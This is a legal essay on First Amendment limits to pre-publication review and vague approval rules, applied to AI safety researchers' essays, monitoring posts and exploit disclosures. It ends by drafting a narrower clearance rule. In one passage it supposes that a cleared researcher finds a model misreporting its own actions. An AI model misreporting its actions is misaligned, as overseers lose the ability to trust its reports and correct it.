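Ralph McGehee, another former CIA officer, submitted an article in March 1981 that accused the agency of deceiving the world about the revolt in El Salvador. Four days later, the CIA told him that parts of it were classified as Secret. He published the article without those parts and sued. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), Judge Patricia Wald ruled for the CIA, but she wrote that the government has no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material. She also rejected the presumption in the government's favor. The CIA must explain its deletions "with reasonable specificity", and judges should defer to its view of the harm from publication only if the explanation is rational.

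In a separate statement, Wald pointed out that neither the CIA nor the court weighs the public's need to know a classified fact against the risk of releasing it, and that better explanations would not change this. If officials properly classified a finding that an AI system was unsafe, an author could not overturn the deletion by showing how much the public needed the warning.

### How Frank Snepp lost his profits

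Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. After resigning in 1976, he led officials to believe he would submit his book about the CIA in South Vietnam for review, but he published it without doing so. For purposes of its lawsuit against him, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information.

In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six Supreme Court justices awarded the government all of Snepp's profits from his book, including about $60,000 in advances. This remedy, a constructive trust, treats money earned by betraying a trust as belonging to the person betrayed. The majority reasoned that Snepp's offense was skipping the review, so it did not matter whether the book contained classified information. An order requiring him to submit future writing for review, which the appeals court had upheld, stayed in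 force.

In Snepp v. United States, the Supreme Court dealt with the First Amendment in a footnote. It reasoned that Snepp had signed the agreement voluntarily, and that the agreement was "a reasonable means" of protecting the government's compelling interest in both its secrets and the "appearance of confidentiality" that foreign sources rely on. The evidence of harm was the CIA director's uncontradicted testimony about lost sources.

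Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the CIA would have had to clear the book unchanged, so Snepp's profits did not come from his breach. He also objected that the Court had ruled without full briefing or oral argument, and that the government had asked for the profits only if the Court agreed to hear Snepp's own appeal.

In another footnote, more favorable to authors, the majority wrote that if Snepp had submitted the book and the two sides could not agree on deletions, the CIA "would have borne the burden of seeking an injunction against publication". That conflicts with Haynsworth's view that the author must sue. Agencies have not adopted the footnote's position as a general rule, and McGehee had to bring his own case.

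### The challenge in Edgar v. Haines

In 2019, five former officials and service members, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, challenged the rules of the four agencies in the table. Their appeal brief, *Edgar v. Ratcliffe* (2020), argued that a system built for a few intelligence officers now binds millions of people, including some who never had access to secrets. The CIA received 43 submissions for review in 1977 and 8,400 in 2015.

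The plaintiffs also objected to unclear standards and open-ended delays. The Defense Department could withhold information to protect any "legitimate government interest", and no agency had a binding deadline for finishing a review. Mark Fallon, a former counterterrorism official, waited about seven months for clearance of a book criticizing torture and had to cancel speaking events. The CIA made Melvin Goodman cut a passage on armed drones that relied on public reports, though he had left the agency before such drones existed. Some plaintiffs said they had avoided subjects or given up on articles.

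Judge Paul Niemeyer, writing for a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel in June 2021, rejected these objections:

- He compared the process to a funnel. A broad range of writing goes in because an author may not recognize a secret, but reviewers remove only classified or otherwise sensitive information.
- Someone without a clearance may still have learned something secret at work.
- A former official who repeats a press report may confirm it, so publication elsewhere does not always make a fact safe to repeat.
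- The agencies had target times, and a few slow reviews of books did not make the rules invalid for everyone.

The panel cited the Pickering/NTEU test but reduced it to whether review was "a reasonable and effective means" of protecting secrets. This is much easier for the government to meet than the test the Second Circuit applied in Harman. Niemeyer's funnel also does not resolve the objection about delay. Even if a reviewer eventually removes nothing, review may hold up an essay until the debate it addresses is over. The panel accepted that the rules could reasonably lead authors to censor themselves, which is why the plaintiffs had standing to sue.

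In the petition, the ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute asked the Supreme Court to overrule Snepp or limit it to its facts. They noted that the order against Snepp, unlike the agencies' current rules, required an answer within 30 days and limited deletions to classified information. The Court declined to hear the case in 2022. Because the plaintiffs challenged the rules as a whole, an author can still challenge an unreasonable delay in reviewing a particular manuscript.

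### What a signature gives away

Niemeyer wrote that the plaintiffs had signed the agreements voluntarily and so had waived their right to challenge review. Two years earlier, the same appeals court had refused to enforce a promise of silence made to a city in a signed agreement.

Ashley Overbey said that Baltimore police officers beat, tased and arrested her in her home after she called to report a burglary. She settled for $63,000 and promised not to discuss the case with the news media. When the Baltimore Sun reported the settlement, it quoted a city lawyer who called her "hostile". Readers accused her of provoking the police for money, and she answered them in the online comments. The city then kept half of her settlement, and she had about $11,000 left after paying her attorney.

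The city argued that Overbey had simply sold her right not to speak. Judge Henry Floyd (2019), in *Overbey v. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore*, disagreed, writing for a 2–1 majority. The right not to speak protects people from having to say things, he reasoned, while Overbey had given up speech that she wanted to make. Courts enforce a waiver of this kind only if it meets two conditions:

1. The person made it knowingly and voluntarily.
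2. No public policy outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

Floyd decided the case on the second condition alone, finding that the city's interests, including saving time and money on litigation, did not outweigh the public's interest in open debate about police misconduct. He was especially troubled that the city had bought a critic's silence and then decided for itself whether she had broken her promise.

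Three differences explain most of why the courts enforced Snepp's promise but not Overbey's. The CIA gave Snepp secrets he could not have learned elsewhere, while Overbey wanted to describe what had happened to her. Snepp only had to let the agency read his manuscript before publication, whereas Overbey had to stay silent. The CIA also had evidence of harm to intelligence work.

Consent mattered less in Snepp than Niemeyer implied. The Supreme Court said that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without an agreement, and Wald thought it made no constitutional difference whether a restriction came from a contract or a general rule. A contract may still affect the penalty. Under Standard Form 312, signers assign to the government any royalties they earn from disclosures that break the agreement.

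Niemeyer's opinion does not mention Overbey. Overbey's test should still apply if an agency uses a secrecy agreement to suppress unclassified criticism, because the government would then be giving a benefit in exchange for silence about itself, as Baltimore did.

### Cleared staff at AI developers

An engineer who gets a clearance to install a model on a classified military network usually signs Standard Form 312, and also Form 4414 if the work involves sensitive compartmented information (SCI). These are promises to the government, and they remain binding after a change of employer. Contractors have long faced such limits. Judge Haynsworth cited E. W. Bliss Co. v. United States (1918), in which the government stopped a torpedo manufacturer from revealing the torpedo's design to other customers, though that dispute concerned sales rather than a warning to the public.

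An engineer at an AI developer may have more choice than Marchetti, who could not have joined the CIA without signing a secrecy agreement. If the company also has commercial work, the engineer may be able to refuse the clearance and keep a job there. A court would probably treat the engineer's signature as voluntary.

The government cannot classify something merely because a person with a clearance knows it. Under the executive order on classification, the information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. How far review reaches the three statements therefore depends on where the researcher got the information:

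- (a) The essay: neither form requires submission if the essay uses only public sources and does not discuss classified or SCI-related work. If it discusses press reports of a secret program on which the researcher worked, the researcher should submit it, since repeating them could confirm them.
- (b) The monitoring post: a post about the developer's monitoring of its commercial models normally falls outside review. A post about monitoring on a classified network may reveal a weakness in a government system, so the researcher would have to submit it and reviewers would probably refuse.
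- (c) The exploit post: review does not cover a flaw that the researcher found in a public product through ordinary company work. If the same flaw affects the classified version, the researcher should ask an official first, because describing the public flaw may expose the secret system.

Company confidentiality rules may still forbid the monitoring and exploit posts even if the government has no objection.

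The example rule goes further than any of this. If the government required it in a contract, a court following Edgar might accept the broad duty to submit material for review, but it should reject the unlimited power to refuse approval. If the developer adopted the rule on its own, the part that goes beyond the government's requirements would be a private rule, which the First Amendment does not restrict.

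Standard Form 312 also contains a notice about whistleblowing, which the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 requires in government nondisclosure agreements. The notice preserves employees' rights under existing law to communicate with Congress, to report lawbreaking or a substantial danger to public health or safety to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), and to use other whistleblower protections. It creates no new right to publish classified information, so a cleared researcher who finds dangerous monitoring on a military system can rely on it when reporting to an inspector general, but not to justify a public post about the monitoring. Separate statutes protect contractors' employees from retaliation.

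### Unclassified safety findings

If a cleared researcher discovers while working on a defense contract that a model misreports its own actions, and nobody has classified the finding, the older cases favor the researcher on whether the government may ultimately suppress it. Judges Haynsworth and Wald both wrote that the government may not censor unclassified information, and the government accepted that principle in Snepp.

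Edgar weakens this protection because it upheld rules that let Defense Department reviewers remove "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive material that is not classified) and unclassified details that could together reveal a secret. An agency could argue that information about a model's failures fits either description. A standard clause in many defense contracts also forbids the company to release unclassified information about the contract without an official's written approval, unless the information is already public or comes from research designated as fundamental. The clause covers more than secrets, so the reasoning in Snepp gives it little support, but the company may not want to challenge it.

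Officials could also classify the finding after they read the draft. The executive order forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment, but a judge would give weight to any plausible account of how an adversary could exploit the model's behavior. The researcher's strongest evidence would be that the same behavior appears in the public version of the model, where anyone can test it.

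Courts defer most readily to requirements that people submit their writing for review and wait for the result. A researcher who skips a required review can lose the profits from a book even if it contains no secrets, though a blog post usually earns nothing. The greater risk is losing their clearance, and therefore their job. Since Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), courts have rarely questioned decisions to revoke a clearance.

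## Vague standards and the discretion of the approver

The authors who challenged pre-publication review in Edgar objected partly to loosely worded rules. Lawyers often call any such rule vague. Courts distinguish three defects, and a rule can have one without the others:

- "Staff must not publish anything irresponsible about AI" is vague, because nobody can tell in advance what it covers.
- "Staff must not mention AI in public" is perfectly clear but overbroad, because it forbids a great deal of speech that the Constitution protects.
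- "Staff must get approval before publishing test results" is fairly clear and fairly narrow, but it gives the approver unbridled discretion, because it sets no standard for refusing.

All three doctrines limit rules that government makes or compels. A private developer's rule can have the same defects, but the remedies come from contract law and statutes.

### What makes a rule vague

The ban on vague laws comes from the due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, and courts apply it more strictly when a law affects speech. The leading case began in April 1969, when about 200 people demonstrated outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, in support of Black students' complaints. A jury convicted one of them, Richard Grayned, under an ordinance against willfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City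 of Rockford* (1972), Justice Thurgood Marshall described three harms that vague laws do:

1. They trap people who had no fair warning.
2. They leave police, judges and juries to decide case by case what the law forbids, which invites discrimination.
3. They make people avoid lawful speech as well, because nobody knows where the boundary is.

Grayned still lost on the noise ordinance, although Marshall called the question close. Illinois courts had read similar words in a Chicago ordinance narrowly, and police and juries could measure a disturbance against the school's normal routine. A year earlier, the Court had struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that punished groups on the sidewalk for behavior "annoying to persons passing by", because annoyance depends on who is passing. Lawmakers may therefore use imprecise words whose meaning is clear from the setting.

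People also lack fair warning when officials change a rule's meaning after people have acted. In 2001 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, told stations that it was less likely to find fleeting material indecent. Cher and Nicole Richie then swore during live awards shows, and an episode of NYPD Blue showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. In 2004 the commission announced that a single expletive could be indecent. It applied the new view to the earlier broadcasts and ordered 45 ABC stations to pay $27,500 each. The broadcasters won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) because they had received no notice of the change.

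A federal testing agency would have the same problem if it fired a researcher under a definition of "sensitive" that it adopted after the post appeared. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 make a similar complaint about unfinished policies, but they have no constitutional claim against a private employer.

The Fox opinion also gives drafters a test for vagueness. A rule is vague when people cannot tell which fact someone would have to prove to show a violation. Difficulty in proving that fact does not alone make the rule vague.

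### When a clear rule covers too much

People usually cannot defend themselves by arguing that a law would be unconstitutional if officials applied it to someone else. The Supreme Court makes an exception for speech, because an overbroad law silences people who will never go to court. In Broadrick v. Oklahoma (1973), the Court limited that exception to laws whose overbreadth is "substantial" in comparison with their legitimate uses. Three Oklahoma civil servants, whom the state accused of campaigning among coworkers for their boss, argued that the state's restrictions on civil servants' political activities were so broad that they even banned bumper stickers. The Court rejected the challenge by five votes to four.

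The example rule, which requires approval for "any public statement about AI safety", would probably be overbroad under that test if a government imposed it. The rule can legitimately catch technical secrets and dangerous instructions, but these are a small part of what people write about AI safety. The overbreadth argument matters most to the author of the exploit post, because the Constitution protects the essay even without it.

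### Permission without standards

On Good Friday 1963, the minister Fred Shuttlesworth helped lead a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. The city could refuse permits whenever it thought public "welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it. In Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham (1969), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that a law requiring permission to speak must contain "narrow, objective, and definite standards" to guide the official who decides. People may ignore a licensing law that lacks such standards, but they could not ignore the court order in the Walker case, which arose from the same campaign.

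City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer (1988) explains why the lack of standards is enough to condemn such a law, even if no official has abused it. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on city property. He had to give a reason for refusing, but any reason would do. The Cleveland Plain Dealer sued without applying for a permit and won by four votes to three. Justice William Brennan gave two reasons:

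- A newspaper that needs the mayor's goodwill every year may soften its criticism of him, and no court will ever see the articles it did not print.
- Without a standard, a court cannot tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one, because the official can invent an acceptable reason afterwards.

The city asked the Court to presume that its mayor would act in good faith, and Brennan replied that the doctrine rules out that presumption. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that a city that could ban the racks should have more freedom in licensing them.

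In Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement (1992), a Georgia county's ordinance let an administrator set the fee for a parade permit, up to $1,000 a day, and he asked a white nationalist group for $100. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance, five to four, even though the fee was small. The ordinance did not stop the administrator from charging more to groups he disliked, and to estimate the cost of policing he had to predict how angry the message would make other people.

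An approver who asks whether a researcher's essay "may harm the company" has to make the same kind of prediction. The harm would come from how investors, customers and regulators react, so a more convincing essay gives the approver a stronger reason to refuse it.

### Why timing matters

Government employers may use much looser standards when they punish speech afterwards. A federal antipoverty agency fired Wayne Kennedy for publicly accusing his regional director of attempted bribery, allegedly without proof and with reckless disregard for the facts. Federal law allowed dismissal for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". In Arnett v. Kennedy (1974), the Supreme Court held that this phrase was neither vague nor overbroad. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that Congress could not list every kind of misconduct, that agency lawyers would advise employees who were unsure,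 and that the phrase did not cover speech the Constitution protects.

The same phrase would be far weaker as a standard for approving drafts. When an agency dismisses someone for a statement, a tribunal can read what the person said and ask what damage it did, and its rulings gradually define the phrase. An approver can only guess what damage a draft would do, and no tribunal reviews that guess if the researcher abandons the draft. The Second Circuit rejected almost exactly this standard in Harman.

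Marshall's dissent in Arnett compared the statute to the sword of Damocles, which has its effect while it hangs, even if it never drops. He was right that a vague threat of dismissal also makes people cautious. But an employee who speaks despite that threat has at least put the statement before the public, and the agency has to defend its decision if it dismisses them.

### The Pentagon's press credentials

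The most important recent ruling on a rule about "unauthorized" information concerns reporters, not employees. In October 2025 the Defense Department announced that it could revoke the press credentials of anyone it considered a "security or safety risk", on grounds that included "solicitation" of information it had not approved for release. Most credentialed reporters refused to sign a form acknowledging the policy and lost their access. The New York Times sued in December.

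On March 20, 2026, Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the newspaper in *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense*. He relied on *Sherrill v. Knight* (1977), in which an appeals court held that "reasons of security" was too vague a ground for refusing a White House press pass. The appeals court suggested that a standard based on physical danger to the president would be specific enough.

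The department argued that it had defined the risk, and that "solicitation" meant only the crime of encouraging someone to break the law. Friedman replied that the policy covered ordinary questions. A reporter cannot know whether the answer to a question will contain something unapproved, and the department recognizes 113 categories of sensitive unclassified information. At the hearing, the government's lawyer promised a narrower reading, which Friedman took as further evidence that the text was impenetrable.

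Friedman also found that the policy gave officials unbridled discretion. A reporter who received unapproved information "may" be a risk, and a reporter deemed a risk "may" lose the credential, so officials could always decide either way. They had given a credential to the activist James O'Keefe, who had pleaded guilty to the kind of offense that the policy treated as presumptively disqualifying. They had objected to the Washington Post's request for tips but not to a nearly identical one from the pro-Trump activist Laura Loomer. His point was that the policy allowed all of these decisions and would also have allowed the opposite ones.

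Three days after the ruling, the department issued a new version. It replaced "solicitation" with "intentional inducement of unauthorized disclosure", required that the reporter know the employee was not authorized to disclose the information, and listed six kinds of conduct that were always allowed. On April 9, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that this version violated its earlier order. Officials could presume that a reporter who offered a source anonymity knew the disclosure was unauthorized, and the new text did not explain how to rebut the presumption. One of the six kinds of allowed conduct was asking questions of staff who were authorized to speak, but reporters often cannot know who is authorized.

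The government has appealed both rulings. It asked the appeals court to suspend only the part that let reporters walk around the Pentagon without an escort (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense*). The court agreed in April. It sided with the government on escorts again in July, by two votes to one (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026). At a hearing on November 16, one judge said the department had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing" (Dreid, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*, 2026). No decision on the appeal appears to be public.

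Friedman's opinions do not bind other courts, and judges allow agencies more flexibility with their own staff, who can learn what the categories mean and ask a supervisor. His reasoning on discretion applies to employees more easily, because training does little to help a researcher at a federal agency if the approver is free to approve or reject the same text.

### Vague terms in a private contract

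The due process clauses do not bind a private developer, but a developer that sues over a vague promise has to persuade a judge to enforce it under contract law.

Jessica Denson worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and signed its standard agreement. She promised not to disclose confidential information, which included anything that Trump "insists remain private or confidential", and never to disparage him, his companies, his family or their companies. After she sued over alleged sex discrimination, the campaign began arbitration against her for breaking the agreement and won about $50,000, but a state appeals court threw out the award.

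In Denson v. Donald J. Trump for President (2021), Judge Paul Gardephe of the federal court in Manhattan held that both clauses were invalid under New York contract law. They had no time limit and were so broad and vague that a former employee could not know what she was free to say. He found that the campaign had used them to suppress criticism rather than to protect legitimate interests, so he declined to narrow them. A later settlement released other people who had signed the campaign's agreements.

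Gardephe's reasons closely resemble the constitutional ones, and the clause covering whatever Trump "insists" is private gave him the discretion that Lakewood gave its mayor. But his ruling is one trial judge's application of New York law to an extreme agreement. A developer could distinguish it by showing that its own clause protects specific trade secrets and that it has never sued a critic. California courts would start from a state law against restraints on working in one's profession. In Brown v. TGS Management (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively kept a man from working in his field.

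Contract law also limits an approver's discretion, though only slightly. In Dalton v. Educational Testing Service (1995), New York's highest court held that a party with discretion under a contract must not use it arbitrarily or irrationally. The testing company had refused to release a student's score without properly considering his evidence that he had taken the test himself. The court ordered the company to consider that evidence in good faith, but did not order it to release the score. A researcher whose employer ignored a request to publish an essay might likewise win only a new decision, after public interest in the essay had passed.

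These doctrines are most useful to former employees who face a lawsuit and do little for current employees who work at will. Labor law helps those current employees more, because the National Labor Relations Board can review ambiguous workplace rules before an employer applies them.

### Three phrases and three statements

Suppose that the drafters of the example rule hear these objections and write: "Staff must obtain approval before publishing sensitive information about safety that may harm the company." They have added three limits, but reasonable readers could apply each of them differently:

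| Phrase | The essay | The monitoring post | The exploit post |
|---|---|---|---|
| "safety" | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear, since many developers treat flaws of this kind as "security" |
| "sensitive information" | Not covered, unless a summary of public facts can be sensitive | Unclear, since the rule does not name the person who judges | Covered |
| "may harm the company" | Covered, if it could worry investors or regulators | Covered | Covered if the flaw is in the company's product, but perhaps not if it is in a rival's |

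Under the standard "may harm the company," an approver could block the essay but might approve a post on how to attack a competitor's system. The standard protects the company's interests, which only partly overlap with the public's.

A better draft would pass a simple test. Two people who have never discussed the rule read the same three statements, and both give the same answer about each. The drafters can get close to this by replacing every judgment about a statement's likely effect with a fact about its content:

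1. Staff must submit a text before publication only if it contains (a) code, prompts or step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw that the maker of the affected system has not announced as fixed; (b) the organization's unpublished source code, model weights or passwords; or (c) information that another organization supplied under a written promise of secrecy.
2. The publications officer must answer within five working days. If no answer arrives, the author may publish.
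3. The officer may refuse only by marking a passage and naming the item in paragraph 1 that it contains. Criticism, embarrassment and loss of business are not grounds for refusal.
4. A refusal under item (a) ends when the maker announces a fix, or after 90 days.
5. No other text needs approval.

Both readers would now agree that the essay and the monitoring post can be published without clearance and that the exploit post needs it. They could still disagree about a text that hints at an attack without giving instructions, but they would be disagreeing about what the text contains, and under the Fox opinion such disagreement does not make a rule vague. The rule also avoids the main fault in the Pentagon's second version, because authors can check the relevant facts themselves.

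A developer that wants to review the monitoring post can add an item (d), "descriptions of what the organization's monitoring fails to detect". That wording is just as clear, but the developer has to admit in writing that it wants to control this information. Staff, regulators and judges can then ask for its reasons.

The redraft fixes the vagueness and limits discretion. A federal testing agency could probably defend it, because it resembles the "less burdensome" rule that the Second Circuit left room for. But if Congress imposed it on private researchers, the strict law of prior restraint would still apply, including Freedman's requirement that the censor go to court.

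### Whether precise rules are easy to evade

The Pentagon's lawyers argued that nobody can predict every form that a security risk might take. The argument is stronger for AI, where researchers keep finding model behavior that no one had anticipated. A list of restricted information may omit the most dangerous discovery made after it was written. Someone who wants to publish can also avoid what the list names, for example by describing an attack without giving steps but in enough detail for an expert to reconstruct it.

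Some gaps in a list of restricted items are unavoidable, and a gap could do serious harm if it let through an exploit that could shut down hospitals. But a vague rule doesn't close the gaps, because someone determined to leak will ignore it or post anonymously, and it leads careful people to drop essays that nobody had reason to stop. If the list proves incomplete, the organization can add an item and announce it, as long as the change applies only to later texts.

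Arnett suggests a way to deal with authors who exploit the gaps. An agency can pair the short list for advance approval with a general rule, enforced after publication, against recklessly helping others cause serious harm. Someone who hides a usable attack in an essay would break the general rule, and the agency would have to prove recklessness from the published text. A private developer could adopt the same two rules, and would have a better chance than the Trump campaign did of getting a judge to enforce them.

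## Public forums and limits on time, place and manner

An agency with a precisely worded pre-clearance rule may argue that the rule bans no opinion and only controls how staff express theirs, much as a city controls parades. Courts let government limit the time, place and manner of speech for weaker reasons than it needs to suppress a message. They developed this law mostly in disputes over streets, parks and other government property. Like the rest of the First Amendment, this law binds public bodies, not private developers.

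### Three kinds of government property

In Perry Township, Indiana, school employees carried mail between the teachers' mailboxes at 13 schools. The teachers had elected one union to represent them, and its contract with the school board let it use the mail system but shut out a rival union. The rival sued and lost, five to four, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry Education Association v. Perry Local Educators' Association* (1983). Justice Byron White's majority opinion sorted government property into three kinds:

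| Kind of property | Examples | Limits on government |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional public forum | Streets and parks | To exclude speech because of its content, government must show that the exclusion is necessary to a compelling interest and narrowly drawn. Neutral limits on time, place and manner face an easier test. |
| Designated public forum | University meeting rooms, a city theater, a school board's public meetings | The same standards apply for as long as government keeps the place open. It may open the place only to certain groups or subjects. |
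| Nonpublic forum | A school's internal mail, a military base | Limits must be reasonable, and officials may not use them to suppress a view they oppose. |

White put the mail system in the last group. The YMCA and the Cub Scouts had used it, but only with a principal's permission, and occasional use by outside groups does not turn government property into a public forum. The rival union could still post notices on bulletin boards, hold meetings after school and write to teachers through the US mail. Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that the board had favored one viewpoint by letting in the official union and excluding its critic. White replied that the board had distinguished between the unions by their legal duties, not their opinions.

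A federal AI testing agency's newsletter, mailing list and auditorium would usually count as nonpublic forums. The agency could reserve the newsletter for official business and reject the researcher's essay on AI risk, as long as it did not print essays by other staff that praised its work. The researcher would have a stronger claim to speak at a public hearing. In City of Madison v. Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission (1976), the Supreme Court held that a state could not stop a nonunion teacher from speaking about labor negotiations at a school board's public meeting. An agency that invites public comment on AI policy would have similar trouble excluding its own staff.

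### The Central Park concerts

The test for neutral limits comes from a dispute over the noise from a yearly concert that Rock Against Racism held at a bandshell in New York's Central Park. The bandshell was close to a lawn that the city kept for quiet activities, and neighbors and park users complained. When officials cut the power at one concert, the audience turned hostile. In 1986 the city required every performer at the bandshell to use the city's sound system and technician.

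The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) upheld the requirement, six to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that government may limit the time, place or manner of speech, even in a public forum, on three conditions:

1. It can justify the limit without reference to what the speaker says.
2. The limit is narrowly tailored to serve a significant government interest.
3. Speakers keep ample alternative channels for communicating the information.

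The second condition is looser than it sounds. An appeals court had ruled against the city because the city could have set a volume limit for the group's own technician, or cut off the sound as a last resort. Kennedy wrote that a city need not choose the least restrictive method. A rule meets the condition if the city would serve its interest less well without it and the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in dissent that this amounted to "mandatory deference" to officials, and that the city's control of the sound before it reached an audience was a prior restraint.

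Kennedy marked a limit that matters for pre-clearance when he noted that the group was not claiming that officials could "deny the right to speak altogether". The technician controlled the volume but followed the performers' wishes on the balance of instruments and voices, and the concerts went ahead.

### Parades, picnics and doorbells

Some permit systems meet these conditions. In July 1939, 88 Jehovah's Witnesses marched in single-file groups through the business district of Manchester, New Hampshire, carrying signs such as "Religion is a Snare and a Racket". They had not applied for the parade license that state law required. In Cox v. New Hampshire (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld convictions for marching without one.

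Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes relied on the state court's narrow reading of the law, under which officials could consider only the time, place and manner of a parade and had to treat all applicants alike. Advance notice let the city arrange policing and keep parades from colliding. The law also left the Witnesses free to hand out the same leaflets and show the same signs, as long as they did not march in formation. Hughes contrasted this law with the ordinance in Lovell v. Griffin (1938), which imposed censorship by requiring the city manager's permission to distribute literature of any kind, at any time and in any place.

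The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned a permit for park events with more than 50 people. Organizers of rallies for legal marijuana had received some permits and not others. They argued that the park district should have to go to court whenever it refused one, as film censors must under Freedman. Justice Antonin Scalia, for a unanimous Court, disagreed because the district was not judging speech:

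- Soccer players and picnickers needed the same permit as political activists.
- None of the 13 grounds for refusal concerned what anyone might say. They included an earlier booking and unpaid damage from a previous event.
- The district had to decide within 28 days and explain a refusal in writing. If someone else had booked the spot, it had to suggest another time or place.

Chicago had to ration space because two rallies cannot use the same lawn at the same time. A researcher's online essay does not keep anyone else from publishing, so an agency cannot use that reason to justify pre-clearance.

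Five months after *Thomas*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a village's permit requirement, eight to one, in *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society of New York v. Village of Stratton* (2002). The Ohio village, which had 278 residents, required anyone who went door to door for a "cause" to register with the mayor's office and carry a permit. Permits were free and apparently issued routinely, and the record showed no refusals. The Jehovah's Witnesses who brought the case refused to apply because they believed that their authority to preach came from Scripture.

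Justice John Paul Stevens objected to the breadth of the ordinance, which covered even a resident who crossed the street to urge a neighbor to vote against the mayor. He described three kinds of speakers it would silence even though the village refused nobody a permit. Some people support causes anonymously, and the form put their names in a public file. Others would "prefer silence to speech licensed by a petty official". People who decided on a weekend to join a campaign could not start until the office issued a permit. The ordinance also did little for the village's stated aims. Residents who wanted privacy could put up a "No Solicitation" sign, and a burglar could pose as a surveyor, who needed no permit.

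All three kinds of speakers exist among AI researchers. An agency employee who submits a draft for approval reveals their identity to the managers it criticizes, and someone who wants to answer a misleading news report on Saturday cannot do so in time if the approver is away until Monday. If Congress required private researchers to register before writing about AI, Watchtower would be direct precedent against the law. In a challenge to an agency's rule for its own staff, Watchtower could be used to argue that the rule burdens speech heavily, which a judge would weigh under the Pickering/NTEU test.

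### Is pre-clearance only a limit on manner?

The agency's lawyers would argue that the example rule only adds a step, since staff may still express any opinion. This argument fails every part of the Ward test except perhaps the requirement of a significant interest.

The rule is not neutral, because it applies only to statements about AI safety. Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015) concerned an Arizona town that restricted signs directing people to church services and other events more tightly than political or ideological signs. The Supreme Court held that a law that singles out speech by topic is content-based even if officials are not hostile to any view. Ward had treated the government's purpose as the main question, but after Reed a court looks first at the words of the law. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the classification often decides the case, since content-based laws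 face the strictest review and many neutral laws survive a milder one.

City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022) limited how broadly lower courts could read Reed. Austin let businesses digitize signs on their own premises, but not signs that advertised something located elsewhere. The federal appeals court for Texas ruled for billboard companies that wanted to digitize 84 billboards, holding that the distinction was content-based under Reed (question presented, U.S. Supreme Court's *Austin v. Reagan National Advertising*, 2021). The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, and held that the distinction was neutral on its face, even though an inspector has to read a sign to know whether it advertises something elsewhere (SCOTUSblog's *City of Austin, Texas v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC*). IMLA, an association of municipal lawyers, welcomed the end of this "need to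 read" test and thought the Court had narrowed Reed (*Big Win for Local Government in Supreme Court Sign Case*).

The example rule remains content-based after Austin because it singles out a topic, AI safety. An approver has to read a post to apply the rule, but that alone no longer makes a rule content-based. Austin's code used a sign's text only to determine the location of what it advertised, and it treated a church and a casino alike. Austin would better support an agency rule requiring approval for statements made in the agency's name, because that rule depends on whom the speaker claims to represent.

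The drafters could make the example rule neutral by deleting "about AI safety". Staff would then need approval for nearly everything they might say, including a film review or a letter about school lunches, which brings the rule close to the ordinances in Lovell and Watchtower. Judges would still use the Pickering/NTEU test, so Reed mainly prevents the agency from calling its original rule a neutral limit on manner and requires it to justify restricting speech about AI safety.

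The power to refuse is a more basic problem. In Chicago, an organizer who lost one date could get another, and in Manchester the marchers could have walked separately. A researcher who is refused under the example rule has no other lawful way to make the statement, because the rule covers every public statement in every medium. The approver also decides by reading the message, which Chicago's officials had no reason to do. A promise to refuse very rarely might not save the agency's rule, since Stratton lost even though it had apparently refused no one.

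### Approval on military bases

The Supreme Court has upheld rules that let an official refuse permission to speak, but in a military setting, where obedience has special importance. Fort Dix, an Army training base in New Jersey, banned political speeches and required prior approval to distribute literature, though a sign at one entrance read "Visitors Welcome." In 1972 the pediatrician Benjamin Spock, the People's Party candidate for president, asked to campaign there, and the commander refused.

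The U.S. Supreme Court upheld both rules, six to two, in *Greer v. Spock* (1976). Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the business of such a base is "to train soldiers, not to provide a public forum", however freely civilians can enter. The base had turned away candidates of every party. The commander could refuse to approve a publication only if it presented a clear danger to the troops' loyalty, discipline or morale and Army headquarters agreed.

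Four years later, in *Brown v. Glines* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a member of the armed forces. Captain Albert Glines, an Air Force reservist on active duty, had written petitions to members of Congress and the defense secretary against the service's grooming standards. He knew that he needed a commander's approval to collect signatures on a base, so he began outside. But at a base in Guam he gave the petitions to a sergeant, who collected eight signatures there. The Air Force removed Glines from active duty. The Court upheld the approval rule, five to three, because a commander who cannot review material before it circulates cannot prevent disruption among the troops.

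Lawyers for a civilian agency would quote a footnote in Glines that allows a government employer to impose special restrictions on its staff's speech that are "reasonably necessary to promote effective government". But the footnote was not needed to decide the case, and it is older than the heavier burden that NTEU placed on the government.

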